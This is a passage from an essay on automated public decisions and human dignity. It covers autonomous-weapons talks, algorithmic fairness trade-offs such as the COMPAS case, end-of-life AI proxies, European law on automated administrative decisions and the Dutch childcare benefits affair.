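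Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, draw the opposite lesson and would put dignity first. Campaigners often argue that the weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters, but this argument no longer holds once a machine can. Sharkey's list is better for opposing today's weapons, but a ban meant to last as the technology improves needs an objection that does not depend on errors.

Sparrow, whose earlier argument was about who can take the blame, argues in *Robots and respect* that the most important disagreement is over whether the robot itself does the killing or is only a means by which soldiers kill, like a missile. If the robot does the killing, there is no human relationship between killer and victim, and the lack of respect seems plain. If it is only a means, what respect requires is largely a matter of convention, so using the robot is disrespectful only if people understand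 it that way. Sparrow concedes that this is a weaker basis for a prohibition than critics have claimed, but he thinks it is enough.

### What states agreed in November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

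Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without starting them. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's head of disarmament called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it "watered-down".

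Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night from a treaty advocate's point of view. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States and Israel.

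The missing prohibitions matter more to the dignity argument than the verb does. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Engineers might make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban, but the second would still cover any weapon designed to target people, however much it was improved. Some states replied that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. It contains no express rule that a human must decide on each killing, so an instrument that only restated it would not answer Heyns's and Asaro's objection.

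### Is dignity too vague to grade anything?

Macklin's *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) argues that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. For example, according to the summary of her view in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, people who invoke dignity at the end of life really want patients to control decisions about their own treatment. She concluded that medical ethics could drop the word without losing anything.

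Much of Macklin's argument applies to automated decisions. The claim about data overlaps with privacy and accuracy, the claim to a hearing with due process, and the claim to individual consideration with fairness. An assessor who writes "impact on dignity: moderate" doesn't tell anyone what to fix. This is a reason to spell the claims out, but they still matter under more precise names. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate Macklin started, reports that several critics found uses for the concept beyond respect for persons and their autonomy. The claim about moral weight seems to be one of these uses, since a patient may control every choice about her treatment and still want a doctor, rather than a screen, to tell her that she is dying.

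A more practical objection is that human officials humiliate people too. For *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), the political scientists Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink sent enquiries to German welfare offices under German, Turkish and Romanian names. They report that senders with Turkish or Romanian names received worse answers. A program that gave everyone the same full answer would have treated these people with more respect than the officials did, in at least one important way.

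Some people also prefer not to be seen by another person. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, *It's only a computer*, participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly than those who believed a person was operating it. Someone who has to tell a benefits office about incontinence or a violent husband may feel the same and prefer to avoid the human witness whose absence Susienka counts as a loss.

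People who expect prejudice have another reason to prefer software. Across seven studies, Arthur Jago and Kristin Laurin found that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, and are more interested in being evaluated by one when they fear discrimination. Jago and Laurin warn that this assumption may be wrong, because algorithms can learn discrimination from past human decisions. Susienka concedes that people with a history of biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stop them. The right to a human decision that she argues for therefore seems to be one a person can waive.

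### What the experiments found

In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues published three studies of how people react to decisions made by algorithms, under the title *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, a participant's phrase. They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran online experiments with 325 and 65 others. Participants read different kinds of explanation for an algorithm's decision, in cases such as loan applications, car insurance and promotions at work, and rated how just the decision was. Some of the people interviewed complained of indignity and of being generalised about. The kind of explanation affected the ratings mainly when people saw several kinds side by side, and no kind was clearly best. All the decisions came from algorithms, so the studies can't show that people would have found a human decision more dignified.

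*When eliminating bias isn't fair*, by David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020), compares how people judge personnel decisions attributed to an algorithm and to a human. It reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. People thought the algorithm's procedure was less fair even when the decisions were identical, because they expected it to ignore qualitative information and context and so rely on less accurate information. This is good evidence that people care about individual consideration. It also suggests that part of their complaint is a prediction about accuracy, which may be true of only some systems.

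The claim about moral weight has more support from nine studies that Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published in 2018 as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Participants, mostly a few hundred or fewer per study, disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. This aversion was associated with the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice or presenting it as more expert showed some promise, but the aversion was hard to remove.

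*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people read about a proceeding before a human or an AI judge. The experiments varied whether the person affected got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to understand. Participants rated the human judge as fairer overall, but a hearing and an understandable decision reduced the gap. In some comparisons, an AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The human judge's advantage came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about having a voice. If so, people doubt that a machine will properly consider what they tell it, but don't object to speaking to one as such.

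Later studies found mixed attitudes toward automated decisions. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, especially in emotionally complex cases. Sarah Bankins and colleagues compared human and AI decisions in six areas of personnel management and found that people generally felt more respected by human deciders, though on some measures they preferred good news from an AI to bad news from a human. By contrast, Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands in 2020, who often rated automated decisions as equal to or better than those of human experts.

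The result that fits the dignity argument least well comes from *Thumbs Up or Down*, ten studies of acceptances and rejections that Yalcin published with other colleagues in 2022. People were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections, where one would expect people to mind a machine most. Apparently people like to think that a person saw their merits, but can dismiss a refusal whether it comes from a person or a machine. The studies mostly covered everyday applications, however, and the result may not hold for something as serious as a prison sentence, which few people would dismiss so easily.

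### Can an opinion show that something is wrong?

People can be wronged without feeling wronged, or the reverse. A rejected applicant might rate a procedure more highly because a chatbot said it was sorry, even though nobody considered her case. The woman outside the parking zone may feel insulted by a fair refusal. People whom officials have always treated with contempt may also rate a bad procedure highly. An average rating therefore can't prove or disprove Susienka's argument. Most of the participants in these experiments were also imagining decisions that would never affect them.

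People's opinions are still evidence on narrower points. If readers of a refusal letter can't tell why the office refused them, the letter has failed to give reasons, whatever its author thinks. If people stop applying for a benefit because they dread the procedure, that is a harm in itself. And if Sparrow is right that respect depends partly on convention, then whether a procedure is disrespectful depends partly on what people take it to express. But conventions change. Many callers once found it rude to reach an answering machine, and few do now. A rule based on how people currently feel therefore needs review every few years, unlike a rule based on the need for a hearing.

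### Tests an assessor could apply

An assessor can test whether applicants get a hearing by taking some real refusals, adding a relevant statement from the applicant to each, such as a medical letter or a corrected date, and running them again. If no statement ever changes a result, applicants aren't getting a hearing. The assessor can test the reasons given for refusals by showing the letters to people like the applicants and asking what they would have to dispute or change to get a different decision. If they can't say, the letters need rewriting before the software goes live.

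To check for individual consideration, the assessor can list the facts that most affect the result and mark which are about the applicant and which, like the default rate in her postcode, are about other people. For each fact about other people, someone should explain why the office does not get direct evidence about the applicant instead. Cost is an acceptable reason when the decision is about a parking permit, but a poor one when it is about custody of a child. The same list shows whether the system uses irrelevant facts or turns them into a label for the person's character.

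Testing the software cannot settle the question of moral weight, so the assessor first has to ask whether the public, through its legislature or courts, has reserved this class of decision for a human. Loss of liberty and the use of lethal force are the obvious candidates, and Susienka adds decisions about health and close relationships. If the decision is reserved, the assessor can ask the official who signs it to describe, without looking at the screen, what it will mean for the person and why it is right. An official who has ninety seconds per file will struggle to do this.

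Where the law allows it, the office can also let people choose between a human and a machine, as long as neither is slower or less generous. People have little real choice if the machine answers today and a human takes five months. As with the other criteria, the clerks' own procedure has to pass the same tests. If it fails them, dignity gives little reason to keep routine approvals with the clerks, and the office could use the time it saves to hold hearings for everyone else.

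## What if the decision requires choosing between values?

Night nurses and families with small children both need the last forty parking spaces. Even if the council gave every applicant a hearing, someone would still have to decide which loss to accept. If software allocates the permits, they have to decide before the first application arrives.

### Missing facts, disagreement and hard choices

Some apparent value conflicts come only from a lack of information. The councillors may not know how many nurses finish work after the last bus. If a survey finds that only two do, the council can reserve two spaces for them and give the rest to families, and few people would object. Software can help a lot with such problems because it can estimate facts from large amounts of data.

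In other cases, people agree on the facts but rank the options differently. More data won't change what the nurses and the parents want, but a vote or a compromise can settle the matter. The losing side may accept the result without agreeing with it.

A councillor who has all the facts and no personal stake may still be unable to rank the two plans. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this a hard choice. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, most AI systems assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang adds a fourth possibility, that two options are "on a par". Each is better in some respects, as with two differently qualified job candidates, but neither is better overall and they are not equal.

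A small improvement to one option can distinguish parity from a tie. If forty spaces for nurses were exactly as good as forty for families, a forty-first space for nurses would make the nurses' plan better, so if the councillor is still torn after that change, the original plans were not equally good.

Options that are on a par are still comparable. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) defend Chang's view that people can compare options with different kinds of value. For example, forty spaces for families are clearly better than one space for a nurse and thirty-nine left empty. But Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that parity is an extra difficulty for robots, because it is not transitive. Forty spaces for families may be on a par with both forty and forty-one spaces for nurses, yet forty-one spaces for nurses are better than forty. No points system that gives each plan a single number can reproduce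 this pattern, because it has to treat parity as either a tie or a win for one side.

### Why software needs the trade-off beforehand

A clerk can wait to choose between values until a case requires it, such as when a nurse who works nights and the father of a young child have competing claims. For a program to decide, someone must write a rule for such cases in advance. A council might give three points for night work and two for a child under five, and anyone can read and dispute this scoring.

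With machine learning, the trade-off is in the objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises. Software that learns to imitate the clerks' past decisions also picks up any preference the clerks had for parents. Software that learns to make as few mistakes as possible treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is also a value judgement.

Suppose a court uses a risk score to decide whom to detain before trial. If it considers a wrongful detention and a wrongful release equally bad, it should detain anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 50%. If it considers a wrongful detention five times as bad, the threshold should be 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. A court that detains everyone above 60% is acting as if a wrongful detention were one and a half times as bad, even if nobody there has considered how the two compare.

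The council could also instruct the program to draw lots or to pass hard choices to a person, which is the solution Chang favours. But the software would then have to recognise a hard choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot do this because developers design them as optimisers, even when the agents pursue several objectives at once. Adding up weighted objectives always produces a winner or a tie. An optimiser can instead list every plan that no other plan beats on all objectives, but that list includes easy cases, such as a plan that slightly improves one family's parking and leaves thirty nurses with nowhere to park. Wang therefore considers a human in the loop insufficient in many settings. A council could still refer every case with a narrow points margin to a clerk, but the margin depends on the weights the council has already chosen.

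### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Fairness in risk scores is the best-studied example, because the conflict between values can be proved with simple algebra. Courts in several American states have used a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

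There are at least two reasonable definitions of fairness for a tool that predicts reoffending. The first is that a "high risk" label should mean the same for everyone, so that the same share of people with that label reoffend in each group. The second is that the tool should make mistakes at the same rate in each group, both in wrongly labelling people "high risk" when they would not reoffend and in missing people who would.

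The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how these quantities depend on one another:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled "high risk" who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labels "high risk".

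Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool correctly labels 350 of them. Since 70% of its labels are right, it labels 500 people in all and is wrong about 150 of them, or 30% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 210 of them and wrongly labels another 90 people, or 12.9% of the 700 who do not reoffend. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled in group A as in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups.

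The court can make the false positive rates equal only by giving up something else.

| What the court keeps equal | Labels that are right | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the label and share missed | 70% in both | 30% in both | 30% in A, 12.9% in B |
| Both error rates | 70% in A, 50% in B | 30% in both | 30% in both |
| Reliability of the label and share wrongly labelled | 70% in both | 70% in A, 30% in B | 12.9% in both |

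The identity permits all of these combinations, but a court might not be able to reach every one by moving a threshold. In the second row, 120 more people in group B get a wrong label and nobody in group A is better off. In the third, the tool misses 200 more reoffenders in group A, and their victims may well live in the same neighbourhoods as the people the change protects.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the software's high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore be about 1.6 times as high, even if nothing in the software referred to race. Part of the dispute is factual, because if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates exaggerate the difference, and better data would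 narrow the gap.

### Would a more accurate tool help?

A more accurate tool would harm fewer people. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and 4.3%. That is a large improvement for both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is still 2.3 times as likely to get the label as one in group B. As long as PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, this ratio depends only on how often each group reoffends, which better software can't change.

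Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan prove a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start with calibrated scores, which means that 60% of people with a score of 0.6, for instance, reoffend. The scores in each group then add up to its number of reoffenders, 500 in group A and 300 in group B. If reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, they account for 350 of the 500 points in A and 210 of the 300 in B. The remaining 150 points in A go to 500 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.3, and the remaining 90 in B go to 700, an average of 0.129.

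The two averages can be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the prediction is perfect, so that every reoffender scores 1 and no points remain. If the rates are equal, even a tool that gives everyone the same score can satisfy all the conditions. Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception. A tool that never wrongly labels anyone "high risk" has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses 30% of the reoffenders in each. But the "low risk" label would then mean different things, because 23% of the people with that label would reoffend in A and 11% in B.

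*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), by Richard Berk and colleagues, reports that equal base rates across groups and perfect prediction virtually never occur outside highly stylised examples. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and the choice should depend on what the label is used for. Wrongly labelling someone is the gravest error if the label can lead to jail, but missing someone is probably worse if the label is used to offer help with housing.

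A judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk faces the same arithmetic and makes the same trade-off, but usually nobody counts the judge's errors.

### Should people keep all the evaluating?

One response is to keep value judgements away from machines altogether. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that people should not delegate evaluations to machines. He gives four reasons: nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires, machines should not be in a position to change human values, and people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply.

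Robbins (2025) illustrates the problem of measurement in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* with two examples. A biopsy can show whether software was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no such check exists when software classifies someone as a "good candidate" for a job. Even if the person is hired and does well, a rejected applicant might have done better, and hiring committees reasonably disagree about what "good" means.

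In many decisions, this distinction helps separate the parts that software can handle from those that should stay with people. A court can later check, at least roughly, whether a defendant reoffended, so software may estimate that risk. People should decide whether a 60% risk justifies detention, because that is a value judgment. Similarly, an employer can let software check which applicants hold a nursing licence and have a committee rank them.

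But a committee's ranking can't be verified either. Robbins could answer that committee members can state their considerations and argue about them. Sometimes they do, though the reasons people give afterwards are not always the ones that moved them. His fourth reason also applies only to opaque software. The council's points table shows all its considerations, and a program that applies the table makes no new evaluation. So the distinction rules out software that decides for itself who deserves a space, but it doesn't require a clerk to weigh nurses against families again every morning.

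### Dilemmas on the road

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered choices that cannot be postponed. The transport minister appointed its members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop. Their report's twenty rules say that designers should above all prevent dilemmas, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people.

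The Commission did not think engineers could standardise a choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Such choices depend on the situation and on how the people in it behave. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges that afterwards from the circumstances, and the Commission argued that such a judgement is hard to turn into a general rule beforehand.

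Leaving out a rule is also a choice, because the car will do something anyway. If its brakes fail and it has no instruction, it will probably keep going straight and hit whoever is in front of it. The Commission set several rules for these cases. It prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and any offsetting of victims against one another. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Commission member Christoph Lütge was asked about a child and an older person. He answered that a car should not choose by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

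Yet the Commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This seems to contradict the ban on offsetting victims, unless the ban applies to selecting known people in an emergency and the permission applies to a policy that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be involved. This distinction is sensible, but a car following such a policy will still, in some emergencies, steer towards a particular person.

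The Commission acknowledged that no car yet had the information to reliably predict and weigh the effects of an accident. Its argument against standardising is also strongest for rare emergencies, which all differ. A permit office or a bail court faces the same conflict thousands of times, so it has much less reason to wait and judge each case afterwards.

### Can a machine spare people the burden?

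The philosopher John Danaher sees an advantage in delegating some of these choices to automated systems. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so one has to be sacrificed. His example is a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. A calculation of expected years of life might favour the younger patient, but the doctor would still have an obligation to the older one.

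Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts of desire. Someone who learns that their wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday, but someone who chooses a holiday over a fellowship in New York may still want the fellowship. Similarly, the doctor's regret is reasonable even if she chose as well as anyone could.

People cope with such choices by denying the conflict, by making the choice and living with it, or by getting someone else to choose. Delegating to another person often moves the distress to them, as it did to the content moderators who look at violent posts so that other Facebook users don't have to. A machine presumably feels no distress. Danaher concludes that delegating some tragic choices to machines can reduce the overall burden, as long as people accept the resulting responsibility gap and do not look for somebody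 to blame.

One objection is that someone still chooses to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that handing over a choice can be blameless even when the choice itself wrongs somebody. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are not responsible for where the boundary goes.

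The reply works better for arbitrators than for software, because arbitrators weigh the values themselves, whereas the hospital's software gets its weights from the managers, its developers or past decisions. But Danaher is right that setting a rule for patients one has never met is easier to bear than turning a patient away at the bedside. The rule can provide that relief even if it is public.

Danaher even suggests that opaque systems may sometimes be preferable, because explicit trade-offs make the tragedy harder to ignore. This is the least convincing part of his argument. Opacity relieves the managers, but it also prevents the patient who loses from finding out why. It may be unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, but it is still fair to expect an explanation. Danaher wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such a choice, to stop organisations from calling an ordinary decision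 tragic to escape liability. He also suggests insurance funds for unexpected harm.

When the claims are nearly equal, a lottery is simpler. The council could draw forty names from a hat, so the clerk wouldn't have to choose and nobody would be insulted. Danaher accepts lotteries for such cases but not for dividing a hospital budget, where the claims differ and there are reasons to weigh.

### Choosing in public, before the cases arise

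Danaher also reports an opposing argument, that automation can make a value choice more legitimate. On this view, human deciders make the trade-off between kinds of fairness vaguely in their heads, where nobody can examine it, whereas an organisation has to state the trade-off precisely to program it, so people can dispute it before it affects them.

This is right about the council's points table. Parents can see that night work counts for more, complain to their councillors and vote for someone else. If a clerk quietly favours parents, the nurses may never find out. Parity strengthens the case for a public decision, because if neither plan is better, no expert can discover the correct weights. The authority to choose then matters more than expertise, and elected councillors have more authority than a clerk or a supplier.

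However, clerks can apply a published points table too. Software applies the table more consistently and makes it harder to leave unfinished, but it doesn't make anyone publish it. A supplier that sets the weights in a training objective and calls them a trade secret hides the choice more thoroughly than a clerk could. The German commission asked for public guidance on how to program cars, with review by an independent body.

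Publishing coefficients isn't enough either, since few parents could use them to work out who gets a space. The council should vote on a forecast of who gets spaces under each set of weights, such as 28 for nurses and 12 for families under one and the reverse under another, and set a date to vote again. Even then, the rule can be unjust despite being transparent, since parents may win every vote if they outnumber nurses.

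### An agent that speaks for a patient

A vote is not a legitimate way to settle a conflict between values in one person's own life. Someone near death may have to choose between more time and less pain, and if they can no longer speak, a relative usually has to say what they would have wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could do this. They note that human proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and that more and more old people have no proxy.

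Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, took part in four workshops. Each told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated on two ten-point scales how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. For each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasoning. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

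Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. It matched only 56 of their 75 original choices (74.7%). Based on the published table of decisions, picking the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. Those answers were known only after everyone had chosen, but the comparison suggests that the agent's knowledge of each person added little.

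The nine reversals are hard to interpret. Some participants felt the agent had helped them understand themselves, and the paper's title comes from a woman who said the agent gave her words for her feelings. Others may have just given in to a fluent argument, and one man complained that the agent was too agreeable. A proxy that changes a patient's mind while recording it is not neutral. The scenarios were also simplified and imaginary, and nobody returned for a second session.

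The discussions gave some support to Danaher. One woman wanted resuscitation in most scenarios, though she knew it rarely works, so that her children would not feel guilty about not having tried. Another participant suggested that an agent could spare the children from making the decision. A third would have trusted the agent over relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. But others wanted a doctor or relative to make the final decision, and one man said the decision was too painful for a bot to make.

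Sim and her colleagues favour an advocate, an agent that states and explains the patient's wishes but does not make the final decision. This fits the evidence better than a proxy that can decide for the patient, because nine of the fifteen participants changed at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. An advocate's record would need a date and regular review while the patient could still correct it. One participant's mother had told him that she wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the opposite. A recent statement in her own words might have helped him without requiring software to make the decision.

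## Who handles the case the rule did not foresee?

A council can publicly settle the conflict between nurses and families, publish its points table, and still refuse a permit to a live-in carer who is registered at another address. None of the councillors meant to exclude her, but they used the population register to determine who lives in the zone because it is nearly always right. Somebody therefore has to notice that the result makes no sense and have the power to change it.

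### Why general rules misfire

Aristotle gave the classic explanation of why rules fail in some cases in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but human affairs vary too much for any general statement to be right every time. When a law's wording covers a case its author did not foresee, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

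The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes two ways a rule can miss its purpose. A restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to let customers eat in peace, covers too much because it keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and too little because it does nothing about a customer who shouts. The permit rule has both faults, since it refuses the carer and gives a permit to a man who moved abroad without telling the register.

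Schauer also raises a difficulty for Aristotle. Officials who set a rule aside whenever it gave the wrong result would be deciding by its purpose, and might as well not have the rule. Anyone who wants the predictability of rules has to accept some wrong results. The council therefore has to decide how bad a result must be before anyone may depart from the rule.

It could instead have adopted what lawyers call a standard, an open test such as "anyone with a genuine need to park in the zone". The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that only rules, not standards, suit automation. A programmer who automates a standard has to decide beforehand what it means, and so writes a new rule without the debate and publicity that lawmaking requires. Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn fixed rules into code. Citron describes a Colorado benefits system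 in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

Language models have weakened the technical half of her argument, because they can now read a letter and give a plausible opinion on whether a need is genuine. But an office that relies on that opinion still gives a model a choice that lawmakers left to an official.

### Germany's two conditions

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (freedom to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal requirement). The provision on broadcasting fees, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, likewise lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically only where there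 is no discretion or margin of appreciation.

In *Germany*, a survey of the law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report that authorities have made little use of section 35a since its introduction in 2017, mainly for fee notices and vehicle registration. Whether an official has discretion is also an imperfect guide to whether a decision can be automated. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" gives an official no discretion in the German sense, because courts can fully review how the official applied it, yet an algorithm can hardly apply it. Conversely, an official may have discretion on paper but only one lawful option in the circumstances, and automation may then be permissible.

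An authority that automates decisions must also consider anything the person has told it that matters to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. The Landtag Baden-Württemberg (2021) copied this duty into state law along with section 35a. The duty would require a German permit office to read the carer's letter, but the letter would help her only if the permit rule made her circumstances relevant.

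Tax law is looser and, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, lets the tax office automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A case reaches an official if a risk system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special section of the return. The taxpayer's request is the most useful of these for catching exceptions, because taxpayers often know of unusual circumstances that the software does not detect.

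### Finland's test and Austria's objection

Finland's law on automated administrative decisions, in force since 1 May 2023, looks at the task more than at the wording of the statute. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which works under the law, describes its conditions:

- The matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or a human has already dealt with the points that do.
- The software follows processing rules that the authority set beforehand.
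- Any matter that does not meet the conditions goes to a human.
- The authority tells the person that it decided automatically, and the person can apply for a review of a negative decision.

Software can therefore complete a case that requires judgement once a person has supplied it. For example, a clerk could confirm that the carer lives in the zone, and the program could do the rest. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Finnish Customs also sends some suitable cases to staff, partly at random, and does not automate sanctions. Systems already in use had 18 months to adapt, according to the pension insurer Varma.

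Other governments are removing limits on automated discretion. Bavaria's parliament has passed a law that in principle allows AI to make discretionary decisions across the whole administration, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The minister responsible named grants, market licences and simple building permits as the first sensible uses, while a Green opponent called the law a blank cheque.

A draft from Germany's federal interior ministry would drop the need for a special legal provision each time, according to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*. Officials would still handle complex balancing decisions, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and cases where the applicant gives good reasons for a closer look. The federal cabinet was due to discuss the reform in the second week of December 2026, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, an investors' news report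 based on Reuters.

Austria relies on a right to object rather than excluding discretionary decisions from automation. The law that its lower house passed in September 2026 covers decisions involving discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that the government says it will allow full automation only for mass decisions that it lists in a regulation, such as those on similar grant applications. Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks without giving reasons, which cancels the decision and requires the authority to issue a new one.

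This right is generous to people who use it, but the carer may not use it, because the refusal letter correctly states that she is not registered in the zone and she may not know that the council never meant to exclude people like her.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known recent case of a state enforcing a rule without exceptions. The Netherlands paid parents an allowance in advance, which they combined with a contribution of their own to pay the childcare provider. They later had to prove the hours and the costs. If they could not prove they had paid the full cost, the tax office usually reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

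Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000 of it, and she could prove payments of only €9,400. A proportionate correction would take back 6% of the allowance, or €540. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she had to repay the full €9,000.

The tax office held that it had no choice under the 2005 law, which contained no hardship clause that would have let officials spare her. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax office could reduce the amount in proportion. The relevant wording of the law had not changed, so officials and judges had probably been able to make exceptions all along. In 2021 the Council conceded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

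Officials made matters worse when a fraud team stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the team's treatment of 232 such families. The tax office also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it had labelled, often on little evidence, as acting with intent or gross negligence.

*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, from the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, summarises a November 2026 court ruling about one mother. Over eight allowance years, the tax office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000, part of it rightly. To collect the debts, it made deductions from her housing and healthcare allowances and seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month. She said she lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute it. The court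 called her family's case exceptional.

About 26,000 parents were wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019, according to early counts. By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

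### What the law did and what the software did

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored applications for the likelihood of error. Officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a foreign nationality raised the score and that the officials received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

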